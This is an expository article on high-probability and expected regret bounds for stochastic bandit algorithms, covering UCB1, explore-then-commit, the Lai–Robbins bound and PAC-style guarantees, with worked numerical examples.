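# High-probability and expected regret bounds for bandit algorithms

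## Bandit problems and the meanings of regret

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with random payoffs, without knowing their average payoffs. For example, a doctor might choose between two treatments for each new patient, or a website might choose which version of a page to show each visitor. Each choice brings a reward and information about the chosen option only, so the learner has to balance exploration (trying options to learn about them) against exploitation (choosing the option that looks best so far). A bandit algorithm is a rule for making these choices. Its regret is how much less reward it earns than it would by always choosing the best option.

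Regret is random, so an algorithm may have low regret on one run and high regret on the next, even on the same problem. Theorists therefore prove two kinds of guarantee. Expected regret bounds limit the average regret over all possible runs, while high-probability bounds limit the regret on all but a small fraction δ of runs, as in Valiant's "probably approximately correct" learning.

The bandit problem goes back to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who had medical trials in mind. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) traces the name to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in mice and then in people. They had a two-lever machine built for the human subjects and called it a "two-armed bandit", after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Herbert Robbins introduced regret in 1952.

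### The model

A K-armed stochastic bandit has K options, called arms. Arm i has a fixed reward distribution Pᵢ with mean μᵢ. At each play t = 1, 2, …, n, the algorithm, or policy, chooses an arm Aₜ based only on its earlier choices and the rewards they produced, then receives a reward Xₜ drawn from that arm's distribution. The number of plays n is called the horizon. A policy that does not use n to make decisions is called an anytime policy.

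The largest mean is μ*. The gap of arm i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, the average loss from playing that arm once, and Tᵢ(n) is the number of times the policy plays arm i in n plays.

Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the difficulty with a player who has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars, and the right one paid 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The averages are 4 dollars and 2 dollars, and the player has 20 pulls left. The left lever looks better, but one more win in the right lever's five pulls would have made the averages equal.

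Most of the numerical examples below use the same problem with two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The better arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 and the worse arm with probability 0.4, so the gap is 0.2.

### Three quantities called regret

The realised regret compares the reward actually earned with the average takings of the best arm:

R̂ₙ = nμ* − (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)

The pseudo-regret replaces each reward by the mean of the arm that produced it:

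R̄ₙ = nμ* − (μ_A₁ + μ_A₂ + … + μ_Aₙ) = Σᵢ Δᵢ Tᵢ(n)

The expected regret is the average of either quantity over all possible runs:

Rₙ = E[R̂ₙ] = E[R̄ₙ] = Σᵢ Δᵢ E[Tᵢ(n)]

Realised regret depends on both the random rewards and the policy's choice of arms. Pseudo-regret is random only through the choice of arms. It varies from run to run even for a deterministic policy, because the choices depend on earlier rewards. Expected regret is a fixed number. By the last formula, bounding how often the policy plays each suboptimal arm is enough to bound expected regret, which is why many proofs in the field consist of counting these plays.

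Terminology varies between papers, so a reader comparing two theorems has to check which quantity each one bounds. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, call the realised regret "empirical regret", while Lattimore and Szepesvári call it "random regret". Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, call it "expected-payoff regret" and call pseudo-regret "expected-expected regret". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, use "regret" to mean the expectation.

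### How much of the regret is noise

The two random quantities differ by a noise term. Let Nₙ be the sum over all plays of Xₜ − μ_Aₜ, the amount by which each reward exceeds the mean of its arm. Then

R̂ₙ = R̄ₙ − Nₙ

The noise has mean zero even though the policy chooses arms based on earlier rewards, because the expected value of each new reward is its arm's mean regardless of what happened before. The noise is typically of order √n, which can be much larger than the loss from bad choices.

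If a good policy plays the worse arm 115 times in the two-armed example with n = 10,000, its pseudo-regret is 115 × 0.2 = 23. Each reward has variance 0.24 on either arm, so the noise in the total reward has a standard deviation of √(0.24 × 10,000), or about 49. A run with noise one standard deviation above zero has a realised regret of 23 − 49 = −26, so the policy has earned more than the best arm earns on average. A run with noise one standard deviation below zero has a realised regret of 23 + 49 = 72. The noise is even larger relative to the pseudo-regret after a million plays, when its standard deviation is 490 and a policy whose pseudo-regret grows like log n might have a pseudo-regret of 34.

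Simchi-Levi and colleagues work with pseudo-regret because this noise is present even if the policy plays the best arm every time. Lattimore and Szepesvári likewise consider pseudo-regret arguably the better measure of a policy's skill. The argument for realised regret is that it counts the rewards the user actually receives. Burtini and colleagues recommend it where variation between runs matters, for instance to someone who cares about the largest loss during a run. The choice matters little for bounds well above √n but a great deal for bounds of order log n.

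### Three inequalities

Nearly all the arguments about regret use a few facts from elementary probability.

Markov's inequality turns an average into a probability. If a random quantity Y is never negative, then for any x > 0

P(Y ≥ x) ≤ E[Y] / x

If the expected regret is 23, then by Markov's inequality the pseudo-regret reaches 230 on at most 10% of runs. The inequality does not apply to realised regret, because it can be negative.

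Hoeffding's inequality is much sharper, but it requires rewards that rarely stray far from their mean. The usual condition is that they be sub-Gaussian. A reward X with mean μ is σ-sub-Gaussian if

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly, and any reward that lies between 0 and 1 meets it with σ = 1/2. Let μ̂ be the average of m independent rewards from one arm. Then

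P(μ̂ ≥ μ + ε) ≤ exp(−mε²/(2σ²))

and the same bound holds for the chance that μ̂ falls below μ − ε. The proof applies Markov's inequality to exp(λ(μ̂ − μ)), which is never negative. Averaging m independent rewards shrinks σ to σ/√m, so the probability is at most exp(λ²σ²/(2m) − λε), and the choice λ = mε/σ² makes this as small as possible. For example, after 200 plays of an arm with rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that its average is at least 0.1 too high is at most exp(−4), or 1.8%.

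One can also fix the failure probability first and solve for the error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ μ̂ + σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/m)

The right-hand side is an upper confidence bound on the mean.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of plays m fixed in advance, but a bandit policy decides how often to play an arm after seeing its rewards. The union bound solves this problem. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If the confidence bound for each possible count from 1 to 10,000 fails with probability at most one in a million, the probability that any of them fails is at most 1%. So with probability at least 99%, the bound holds for whichever of these counts the policy reaches.

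### Two policies

The simplest sensible policy is explore-then-commit. It plays every arm m times and then plays the arm with the highest average reward for all remaining plays. Burtini and colleagues call the same idea ε-first, where exploration takes up the first εn plays, and note that website designers know it as A/B testing.

Its expected regret has two parts. With two arms, a gap Δ and rewards between 0 and 1, exploration costs mΔ. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the difference between the two averages, shows that the policy commits to the worse arm with probability at most exp(−mΔ²), and such a mistake costs at most nΔ. Hence

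Rₙ ≤ mΔ + nΔ exp(−mΔ²)

For the running example with 10,000 plays this gives:

| Plays of each arm (m) | Cost of exploring | Expected cost of a wrong commitment, at most | Bound on expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 271 | 281 |
| 100 | 20 | 37 | 57 |
| 150 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 400 | 80 | under 0.01 | 80 |

The best choice is close to 150, but finding it requires knowing the gap, which users rarely do. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that if m can depend only on n, the best achievable guarantee across all gaps is of order n^(2/3).

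UCB1, which Auer and colleagues analysed for rewards between 0 and 1, does without both the gap and the horizon. It first plays each arm once. After t plays, with arm i having been the choice Tᵢ times and having average reward μ̂ᵢ, it next plays the arm with the largest value of

μ̂ᵢ + √(2 ln t / Tᵢ)

This is an upper confidence bound, and any policy that plays the arm with the highest such bound is a UCB policy. The added term is large for arms with few plays, so an arm can have the highest bound either because its average reward is high or because it has been played few times. Suppose that after 100 plays one arm has averaged 0.6 over 80 plays and the other 0.4 over 20. Their bounds are 0.94 and 1.08, so UCB1 plays the arm with the lower average.

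The size of the added term comes from Hoeffding's inequality: for any fixed count, the true mean lies above the bound with probability at most t⁻⁴. Once a worse arm has had 8 ln n / Δᵢ² plays, its added term is no more than half its gap. From then on UCB1 can choose it only if the average of the best arm is unusually low or that of the worse arm unusually high. A union bound over all plays and counts shows that such accidents add only a constant to the expected number of plays. The result is that, for every n,

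Rₙ ≤ 8 Σ (ln n)/Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

where the first sum runs over the arms with a positive gap. In the running example the bound is 369 at 10,000 plays. Playing the worse arm throughout would cost 2,000.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that no policy can avoid logarithmic growth in regret if it also performs well on other problems. The condition is necessary because a policy that always plays arm 1 has zero regret whenever arm 1 is best. A policy is called consistent if its expected regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n (n^0.01, for example) on every problem in the class under study.

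The bound depends on how hard it is to tell two reward distributions apart, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this. For distributions P and Q over a finite set of values,

KL(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The logarithm is the evidence that an observation x gives for P over Q, and the divergence is its average when observations come from P. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if P can produce a value that Q cannot, since one such observation rules out Q. For two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities p and q, and 0 otherwise, it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

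Write P* for the reward distribution of the best arm. The Lai–Robbins theorem, which they proved for families of distributions with one real parameter, is that every consistent policy satisfies

lim inf (n → ∞) Rₙ / ln n ≥ Σ Δᵢ / KL(Pᵢ, P*)

with the sum again over arms with a positive gap. In words, a consistent policy must play each worse arm about ln n / KL(Pᵢ, P*) times on average, because with fewer plays it could not safely rule out that this arm is the best one.

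The argument compares two problems. Take the original problem, and a second one that is identical except that arm i is now slightly better than all the others. A policy that rarely plays arm i does well on the first and loses an amount proportional to n on the second. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that for any policy the two expected regrets Rₙ and R′ₙ satisfy

Rₙ + R′ₙ ≥ c n exp(−d E[Tᵢ(n)])

Here d is the divergence between the two versions of arm i, c is a positive constant that depends on the gaps, and the expectation is taken under the first problem. If the policy is consistent, the left-hand side grows more slowly than any positive power of n. The exponential must then shrink almost as fast as 1/n, so E[Tᵢ(n)] must be at least about (ln n)/d. For well-behaved families of distributions, d can be made arbitrarily close to KL(Pᵢ, P*).

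In the running example the divergence is 0.081, so the formula gives about 114 plays of the worse arm at n = 10,000 and a regret of 23, the figure used in the noise example. This is a guide rather than a strict minimum, because the theorem concerns the limit of large n. The UCB1 guarantee of 369 is about 16 times larger. Auer and colleagues narrowed the gap with a more complicated policy, UCB2, and for arms that pay 0 or 1 a later policy, KL-UCB, matches the lower bound in the limit. A policy that matches the bound in this way, including its constant, is called optimised.

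### One fixed problem or the worst of all problems

The logarithmic bounds describe a fixed problem as n grows. They contain 1/Δᵢ, so they become useless when a gap is very small. Suppose the two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, and n = 10,000. The Lai–Robbins formula gives about 46,000 plays of the worse arm, which is more than the total number of plays. The UCB1 bound is above 7,000, although no policy can have a pseudo-regret above 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

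A worst-case bound reverses the order by fixing n first and then taking the problem on which the policy does worst. Such a bound follows from a logarithmic one by splitting the arms at some gap threshold Δ. Arms with smaller gaps contribute at most nΔ to the regret in total, and each arm with a larger gap contributes at most a constant times (ln n)/Δ. Choosing Δ near √(K ln n / n) balances the two parts and yields a bound of order √(nK ln n). For a UCB policy tuned to the horizon, with 1-sub-Gaussian rewards, Lattimore and Szepesvári obtain 8√(nK ln n) plus three times the sum of the gaps.

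No policy can do much better. Distinguishing two means that differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² plays, and at least one of the K − 1 arms other than the apparent best gets no more than n/(K − 1) plays on average. A gap of about √((K − 1)/n) on that arm is therefore too small to detect reliably, so the policy's regret is of order √((K − 1)n) on at least one problem. With two arms and 10,000 plays, this gap is around 0.01, as in the example just given. Much larger gaps are easy to detect, and missing much smaller ones adds little regret.

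The same UCB policy satisfies both kinds of bound. Its expected regret is of order log n on each fixed problem and of order √n, up to a logarithmic factor, on the worst problem for each n.

All these results assume that rewards come from fixed distributions. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, makes no statistical assumptions about the rewards, so even an adversary may choose them.

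## What expected regret leaves out

The bounds derived so far limit the average regret over all runs. Two policies can have the same average when one loses a similar amount on every run and the other usually loses little but occasionally plays a worse arm almost to the end. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, call expected regret "only a coarse summary" of how an algorithm behaves. They give the example of clinical trials, where a run with very high regret can mean that many patients receive the worse treatment.

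### High-probability bounds

A policy satisfies a high-probability regret bound b with failure probability δ if

P(R̄ₙ > b) ≤ δ

For example, if b = 100 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs have a pseudo-regret of 100 or less. An expected regret bound has the form E[R̄ₙ] ≤ b instead. Both definitions also apply to realised regret, with R̂ₙ in place of R̄ₙ.

The bound b usually depends on n, the problem and δ. We write it as B(δ) when only the dependence on δ matters. A smaller δ requires a larger b, because the bound has to cover more of the unlucky runs. The smallest b that works for a given δ is the (1 − δ) quantile of the regret, so for δ = 0.05 it is the 95th percentile.

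The definition does not limit the regret in the remaining runs. It may be slightly above b or as large as nΔmax, the regret from playing the worst arm every time, where Δmax is the largest gap.

### Five plays of each machine

Burtini and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of bound with a player choosing between two slot machines. The player tries each machine five times and then plays the one with the better results forever. A few lucky wins can make the worse machine look better, and the player never discovers the mistake. They write that the expected regret of this strategy "may be low", but its variance is high.

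The claim comes without win rates, but it is easy to check with rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The worse machine wins more often than the better one in 26.0% of runs, and the two tie in 23.5%. A player who settles ties with a fair coin therefore chooses the worse machine in 26.0 + 11.8 = 37.8% of runs.

The five trials of the worse machine cost 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. After that the player loses nothing if the choice was right and 0.1 per play if it was wrong, so

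Rₙ = 0.5 + 0.0378 (n − 10)

The expected regret is therefore linear in n. It is low only when there are few plays, rising from about 4 after 100 plays to 378 after 10,000 and 3,781 after 100,000. Picking a machine at random for every play would give an expected regret of 500 after 10,000 plays and 5,000 after 100,000. Over the same range, UCB1's guaranteed upper bound for this problem grows only from 737 to 921.

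Burtini and colleagues are right that high-probability bounds for this strategy are very weak. The smallest valid bound is 0.5 if δ is at least 0.378. For any smaller δ it is 0.5 + 0.1(n − 10), or 999.5 after 10,000 plays. But the expected regret reveals the same problem, because the chance of a wrong choice stays at 38% however large n is, while the regret from a wrong choice grows linearly with n.

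### Low expected regret with rare large losses

An example with low expected regret and high variance needs more exploration, so that the policy rarely commits to the wrong arm but still incurs large regret when it does. In this example, two arms have normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and means that differ by Δ = 0.5, and n = 10,000. The policy is again explore-then-commit, and it plays each arm m times before committing. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) lists clinical trials, crowdsourcing and marketing among the uses of such policies.

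The difference between the two averages after exploration is normal with mean Δ and variance 2/m. The policy commits to the worse arm if this difference is negative, which has probability

p = Φ(−Δ√(m/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The pseudo-regret can take only two values. It is mΔ after the right commitment and (n − m)Δ after the wrong one. Hence

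mean = mΔ + p(n − 2m)Δ

standard deviation = (n − 2m)Δ√(p(1 − p))

With 72 plays of each arm, p = Φ(−3) = 0.00135. The table compares this with two longer periods of exploration.

| Plays of each arm (m) | Regret after right commitment | Frequency of wrong commitment | Regret after wrong commitment | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 36 | 1 in 741 | 4,964 | 43 | 181 |
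| 104 | 52 | 1 in 6,400 | 4,948 | 53 | 61 |
| 148 | 74 | 1 in 118,000 | 4,926 | 74 | 14 |

The value m = 72 is one more than the value that minimises expected regret. The value 104 comes from Lattimore and Szepesvári's formula, m = (4/Δ²) ln(nΔ²/4) rounded up, which minimises an upper bound on expected regret. The value 148 is (4/Δ²) ln n rounded up. With m this large, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a failure probability of at most 1/n, and the true probability is about a twelfth of that.

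Playing each arm 72 times before committing gives the lowest expected regret of the three options. But if each play were a patient, one trial in 741 would give the worse treatment to 9,928 of its 10,000 patients. These rare trials account for only 7 of the 43 in expected regret. Playing each arm 148 times instead raises the expected regret by 31 and makes a wrong commitment about 160 times less likely.

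The standard deviation shows a problem with the shorter exploration, but it describes the distribution poorly. Every run has a regret of either 36 or 4,964, so no run is near 181 or near the mean plus one standard deviation. High-probability bounds describe this distribution better. The next table gives the smallest valid bound for three values of δ.

| Plays of each arm (m) | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% | δ = 0.01% |
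|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 36 | 4,964 | 4,964 |
| 104 | 52 | 52 | 4,948 |
| 148 | 74 | 74 | 74 |

Each policy has the lowest bound in one column, so the best choice depends on how rare the user needs failures to be. Like an average, a high-probability bound can hide failures. At δ = 1%, the policy with 72 plays has the lowest bound because its bad runs are rare enough that the bound excludes them.

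Two policies can have about the same expected regret even though the regret varies more under one than the other. Lattimore and Szepesvári simulate explore-then-commit on two normal arms with variance 1, a gap of 0.1 and 2,000 plays, and plot both the mean and the standard deviation of the regret. By the formulas above, 200 and 300 exploratory plays of each arm both give an expected regret of about 45. The standard deviation is 58 with 200 exploratory plays of each arm and 44 with 300.

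These figures are for pseudo-regret. Realised regret also includes noise, which has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100 in the first example. This raises the standard deviation of the regret from 181 to 207 with 72 plays of each arm, and from 14 to 101 with 148 plays of each. The noise hides most of the difference between ordinary runs, but a loss of nearly 5,000 is still unmistakable.

### From an expected bound to a high-probability bound

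Markov's inequality turns an expected regret of Rₙ into a high-probability bound on pseudo-regret:

P(R̄ₙ ≥ Rₙ/δ) ≤ δ

The result is usually weak. For the policy with 72 plays of each arm, it gives a bound of about 4,270 at δ = 1%, although the regret is 36 on 99% of runs. For δ below 0.85%, the bound exceeds 5,000, which is more than any policy can lose on this problem.

The mean alone can't give a better bound than Markov's inequality, which is exact for a random quantity that equals Rₙ/δ with probability δ and zero otherwise. The regret of explore-then-commit has a similar distribution. With 72 plays of each arm, every run has a regret of at least 36, and the excess over 36 has a mean of 6.65. By Markov's inequality, the excess reaches 4,928 with probability at most 6.65/4,928, or 1 in 741, which is exactly how often the algorithm commits to the wrong arm.

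Knowing the standard deviation s as well gives a better bound. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance from the mean yields Chebyshev's inequality, from which

P(R̄ₙ ≥ Rₙ + s/√δ) ≤ δ

At δ = 1%, this gives about 1,850 when each arm is played 72 times and about 215 when each is played 148 times. The true values are 36 and 74, respectively.

Theorists usually aim for bounds that contain ln(1/δ) instead of 1/δ or 1/√δ. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% multiplies 1/δ by 100 but only doubles ln(1/δ). Proving such bounds requires analyzing the whole distribution of the regret, or at least its upper part. *Explore no more* (2015), which deals with rewards that an adversary may choose, says that high-probability bounds are widely considered much harder to prove than bounds on the expectation.

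### From one failure probability to expected regret

Now suppose that a policy satisfies a bound B(δ) for one value of δ. Its pseudo-regret is at most B(δ) on the good runs and at most nΔmax on the others, which make up at most a fraction δ of the total. Therefore

Rₙ ≤ B(δ) + δnΔmax

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same argument works for realised regret with n in place of nΔmax, because the best mean is at most 1 and the total reward cannot be negative.

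The second term is small if δ shrinks fast enough as n grows. If δ is fixed, it is linear in n, and explore-then-commit shows that the expected regret can really be linear too. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that, with two arms and 1-sub-Gaussian rewards, the policy commits to the worse arm with probability at most exp(−mΔ²/4). Exploring each arm (4/Δ²) ln(1/δ) times, rounded up, makes this probability at most δ. It follows that

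P(R̄ₙ > mΔ) ≤ δ for every n ≥ 2m

With Δ = 0.5 and δ = 1%, this means 74 plays of each arm and a bound of 37, which does not change as n grows. The actual probability of a wrong commitment with normal rewards is 0.118%, so the expected regret is

Rₙ = 37 + 0.000589 (n − 148)

Expected regret is 43 after 10,000 plays and 626 after a million. The high-probability bound of 37 holds throughout, because it applies to 99% of runs and the growing losses all occur in the other 1%.

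This example also contradicts Burtini and colleagues, who write that "High-probability bounds are asymptotic" and contrast them with bounds that hold after a finite number of plays. The bound of 37 holds for every n from 148 upwards. A bound on either the average or a quantile of regret can hold at every n or only in the limit. For example, the UCB1 guarantee limits expected regret at every n, whereas the Lai–Robbins theorem concerns expected regret in the limit.

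Most high-probability bounds hold at every n, since their proofs use tools like Hoeffding's inequality that are valid for any number of observations. Some results on the regret tail (the probability that regret exceeds x, as a function of x) are exceptions, such as Panda and Agrawal's lower bound on the tail, which holds only as n tends to infinity. Burtini and colleagues also say that finite-time bounds are often a special form of high-probability bound, which is closer to the usual practice.

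### From every failure probability to expected regret

A bound that holds for every δ between 0 and 1 gives much more information than a bound for one δ. The mean of a quantity that is never negative can be computed from its tail:

Rₙ = ∫₀^∞ P(R̄ₙ > x) dx

The same number is the average of all the quantiles of the regret. Since B(δ) is at least as large as the corresponding quantile,

Rₙ ≤ ∫₀¹ B(δ) dδ

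The result depends on how fast B(δ) grows as δ approaches zero. In the table, a and c are positive constants and M = nΔmax is the largest possible pseudo-regret.

| High-probability bound B(δ) | Resulting bound on expected regret |
|---|---|
| a + c√ln(1/δ) | a + 0.89c |
| a + c ln(1/δ) | a + c |
| c/δ, or M if that is smaller | c(1 + ln(M/c)) |

With a logarithmic bound B(δ) = a + c ln(1/δ), rare failures add at most c to the expected regret. Suppose that a = 50, c = 20 and M = 5,000. Integrating over δ bounds the expected regret by 70. Using B(δ) + δM with a single δ gives a bound of about 180 at best, at δ = 0.4%, because it assigns the maximum regret M to every failure.

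The last row of the table covers bounds obtained from Markov's inequality. For the policy with 72 plays of each arm, c is the expected regret of 43 and the integral is 246. Converting the expected regret to a high-probability bound and back therefore makes it nearly six times larger. Converting a high-probability bound with a logarithm in it to an expected bound loses much less, so theorists often prove the high-probability bound first and derive the expected bound as a corollary.

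Integrating a high-probability bound over δ bounds the expected regret only if a single policy satisfies the bound for every δ. Many policies, including the explore-then-commit policy above, take δ as an input, so each value of δ gives a different policy. Ignoring rounding, the explore-then-commit bound is (4/Δ) ln(1/δ), or 8 ln(1/δ) for a gap of 0.5, and integrating it over δ gives 8. But the policy designed for δ = 1% loses 37 during exploration on every run, so 8 cannot bound its expected regret. The inequality for a single δ applies here instead.

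The same difficulty arises in streaming bandits, where the arms arrive one after another and the learner can keep only a few in memory. *Tight Regret Bounds for Single-pass Streaming Multi-armed Bandits* (2023) considers earlier algorithms that find a nearly optimal arm with probability 1 − δ but guarantee nothing if they fail. With a constant δ, their expected regret is of order n. Balancing the losses from success and failure reduces it to order K^(1/3) n^(2/3) log(n/K). The paper then replaces the single failure probability with a "smooth probabilistic guarantee" and removes the logarithmic factor, leaving expected regret of order K^(1/3) n^(2/3).

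## From Valiant's PAC learning to guarantees on regret

The failure probability δ plays the same role in a regret bound as in probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of learning from examples. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which yes-or-no rules a computer can learn in a feasible number of steps. Researchers have since applied the PAC idea to bandits in three ways. They require a policy to find a nearly optimal arm, to make few bad plays, or to keep its regret low, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

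### Valiant's definition

In PAC learning, examples come independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution D. The learner knows that the correct rule for classifying them belongs to a certain class, but not which rule it is. It outputs a hypothesis f, and the error err(f) is the probability that f misclassifies a new example from D. In its modern form, the definition calls a class learnable if some algorithm achieves

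P(err(f) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every distribution D, every rule in the class and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. The number of examples and the running time may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of variables and the size of the rule.

"Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. Valiant uses an urn that holds many marbles of S kinds to show why a learner needs both. Someone who draws a random sample to learn the kinds will probably miss the very rare ones, so a small error is unavoidable. An unlucky sample may also miss common kinds, so the guarantee needs a failure probability. He proves that, with probability above 1 − 1/h, about 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to find kinds that make up all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles. For ten kinds and h = 100, this is 2,921 draws, whatever the proportions in the urn.

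Valiant's 1984 definition uses a single parameter h, with 1/h as both the permitted error and the failure probability. Valiant remarks that two separate parameters would be more precise. His definition is also stricter about errors than the modern one, because the learned rule may reject some examples it should accept but may not accept any it should reject.

### The number of examples for a finite class

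If the class H is finite, the union bound gives the number of examples directly. Let the learner output any rule in H that classifies all m examples correctly. A rule with error above ε gets all of them right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). The chance that any such rule survives is therefore at most |H| exp(−εm), where |H| is the number of rules. This is no more than δ if

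m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

The calculation assumes that some rule in H is perfect. Without this assumption, the learner can choose the rule with the fewest mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then show that its error is within ε of the best in H, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ)

In a rule of the form "A and B and not C" on ten yes-or-no variables, each variable must be true, must be false, or does not matter, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible rules.

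| ε | δ | Examples if one rule is perfect | Examples otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 312 | 13,028 |
| 5% | 0.01% | 404 | 16,712 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 3,119 | 1,302,756 |

Making δ a hundred times smaller adds less than a third to the number of examples, while making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number by 10 or 100.

Besides having enough examples, a learner in Valiant's sense must find a good rule in polynomial time. If one of the rules in the table is perfect, the learner can do this easily by starting with every possible condition and deleting each one that a positive example violates. For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, the bound above is also polynomial, but finding a good circuit in polynomial time appears to be impossible. Valiant points out that a learner for these circuits could break any cryptographic scheme that is easy to compute, so no such learner exists if secure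 schemes do.

### Finding a nearly optimal arm

A rule resembles an arm that gives a reward of 1 whenever the rule classifies an example correctly. But one labelled example tests every rule at once, while a play tests only one arm. With 59,049 arms in place of the rules, the bound of 13,028 examples becomes 13,028 plays of each arm, or 769 million plays in total.

*Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) calls an algorithm (ε, δ)-PAC if it stops after a bounded number of plays and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs an arm whose mean reward is within ε of the best. The definition does not depend on the rewards the algorithm earns before it stops.

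The naive algorithm plays every arm equally often and outputs the one with the highest average. It makes a mistake only if an arm more than ε below the best arm ends up with at least as high an average, which requires one of the two averages to be off by at least ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, (2/ε²) ln(2K/δ) plays of each arm are enough to keep the probability of a mistake to at most δ. With ten arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this is 1,199 plays of each arm. The total number of plays is of order (K/ε²) log(K/δ).

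The logarithm of K is there because the naive algorithm has to rule out a mistake about each of the other arms. The three authors had already removed it in a conference paper, *PAC Bounds for Multi-armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes* (2002), which reduced the total to order (K/ε²) log(1/δ). Their algorithm, median elimination, plays each remaining arm equally often, discards the half with the lower averages, and repeats until one arm is left.

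A round goes wrong only if every arm close to the best is discarded. Let ε′ be the loss allowed in the round and δ′ its failure probability. The algorithm plays each arm (4/ε′²) ln(3/δ′) times, a number that does not depend on K. The argument then has three steps:

1. The average of the best remaining arm is more than ε′/2 too low with probability at most δ′/3.
2. Otherwise, each arm more than ε′ below the best overtakes it with probability at most δ′/3. The expected number of such arms is at most a fraction δ′/3 of those remaining.
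3. By Markov's inequality, they make up half of the remaining arms with probability at most 2δ′/3. If they make up less than half, at least one arm within ε′ of the best stays in.

The failure probability of the round is thus at most δ′. Median elimination starts with ε′ = ε/4 and δ′ = δ/2, then multiplies ε′ by 3/4 and δ′ by 1/2 after each round, so the losses add up to at most ε and the failure probabilities to at most δ. The smaller ε′ means that each arm needs 16/9 times as many samples as in the previous round, but only half as many arms remain. Each round therefore takes 8/9 as many samples as the one before, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, and the total over all rounds is a constant multiple of (K/ε²) log(1/δ).

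That constant is large. The first round alone takes (64/ε²) ln(6/δ) plays of each arm, or about 30,600 in the example with ten arms, compared with 1,199 for the naive algorithm. At δ = 5%, median elimination as published could need fewer plays than the naive algorithm only if there were more than about 10^64 arms. Its value is theoretical, in that it establishes how the necessary number of plays grows with K.

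Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that no algorithm can improve on this order. Like the proof of the Lai–Robbins bound, theirs compares problems that are hard to tell apart. In the original problem, one arm has mean 1/2 + ε/2 and all the others have mean 1/2. In each alternative, one of the other arms has mean 1/2 + ε instead and is the right answer. If an algorithm plays one of these other arms fewer than a small constant times (1/ε²) log(1/δ) times on average in the original problem, its results will be similar enough in the alternative where that arm is best that it outputs the wrong arm with probability above δ. Each of the other arms therefore needs at least this many plays, and summing over the arms gives the factor K.

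Their proof covers δ below about 0.5%. Chen, He and Zhang (2025) extended the bound to δ above one half in *On the Problem of Best Arm Retention*. The extended bound vanishes as δ approaches (K − 1)/K, as it should, because picking an arm at random without playing fails with probability at most (K − 1)/K.

The lower bound applies to both the average and the maximum number of plays. If the player knows the means but not which arm has which, the average can be smaller than the maximum. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an algorithm for this case that finds a candidate with median elimination at a constant failure probability, tests it against the known best mean, and starts again if the candidate fails. It takes about (1/ε²)(K + log(1/δ)) plays on average, since it can stop as soon as one arm passes. But some runs take much longer, and any algorithm with a fixed limit on the number of plays still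 needs order (K/ε²) log(1/δ). Even-Dar and colleagues quote the smaller average without mentioning that it depends on knowing the means.

### Counting bad plays

In reinforcement learning, an action affects the learner's later situation as well as its immediate reward. Theorists in this field often let the learner continue indefinitely and count its mistakes. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) states the guarantee on this count for learners that act in episodes. A bandit is the special case in which each episode has one play.

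Let N(ε) be the number of plays, over an endless run, of arms with a gap above ε. The policy satisfies a PAC bound if

P(N(ε) > F) ≤ δ

where F is polynomial in K, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The bad plays may come at any time, and the policy never has to announce which arm it considers best. A policy that identifies an arm within ε of the best and then plays it forever satisfies the bound, with F equal to the number of exploratory plays.

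This count separates large mistakes from small ones, which regret does not. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where a few severe complications and many minor side effects could add up to the same regret. But the count leaves out every loss of ε or less, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still lose ε/2 on every play. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms do stop learning once they have found something good enough.

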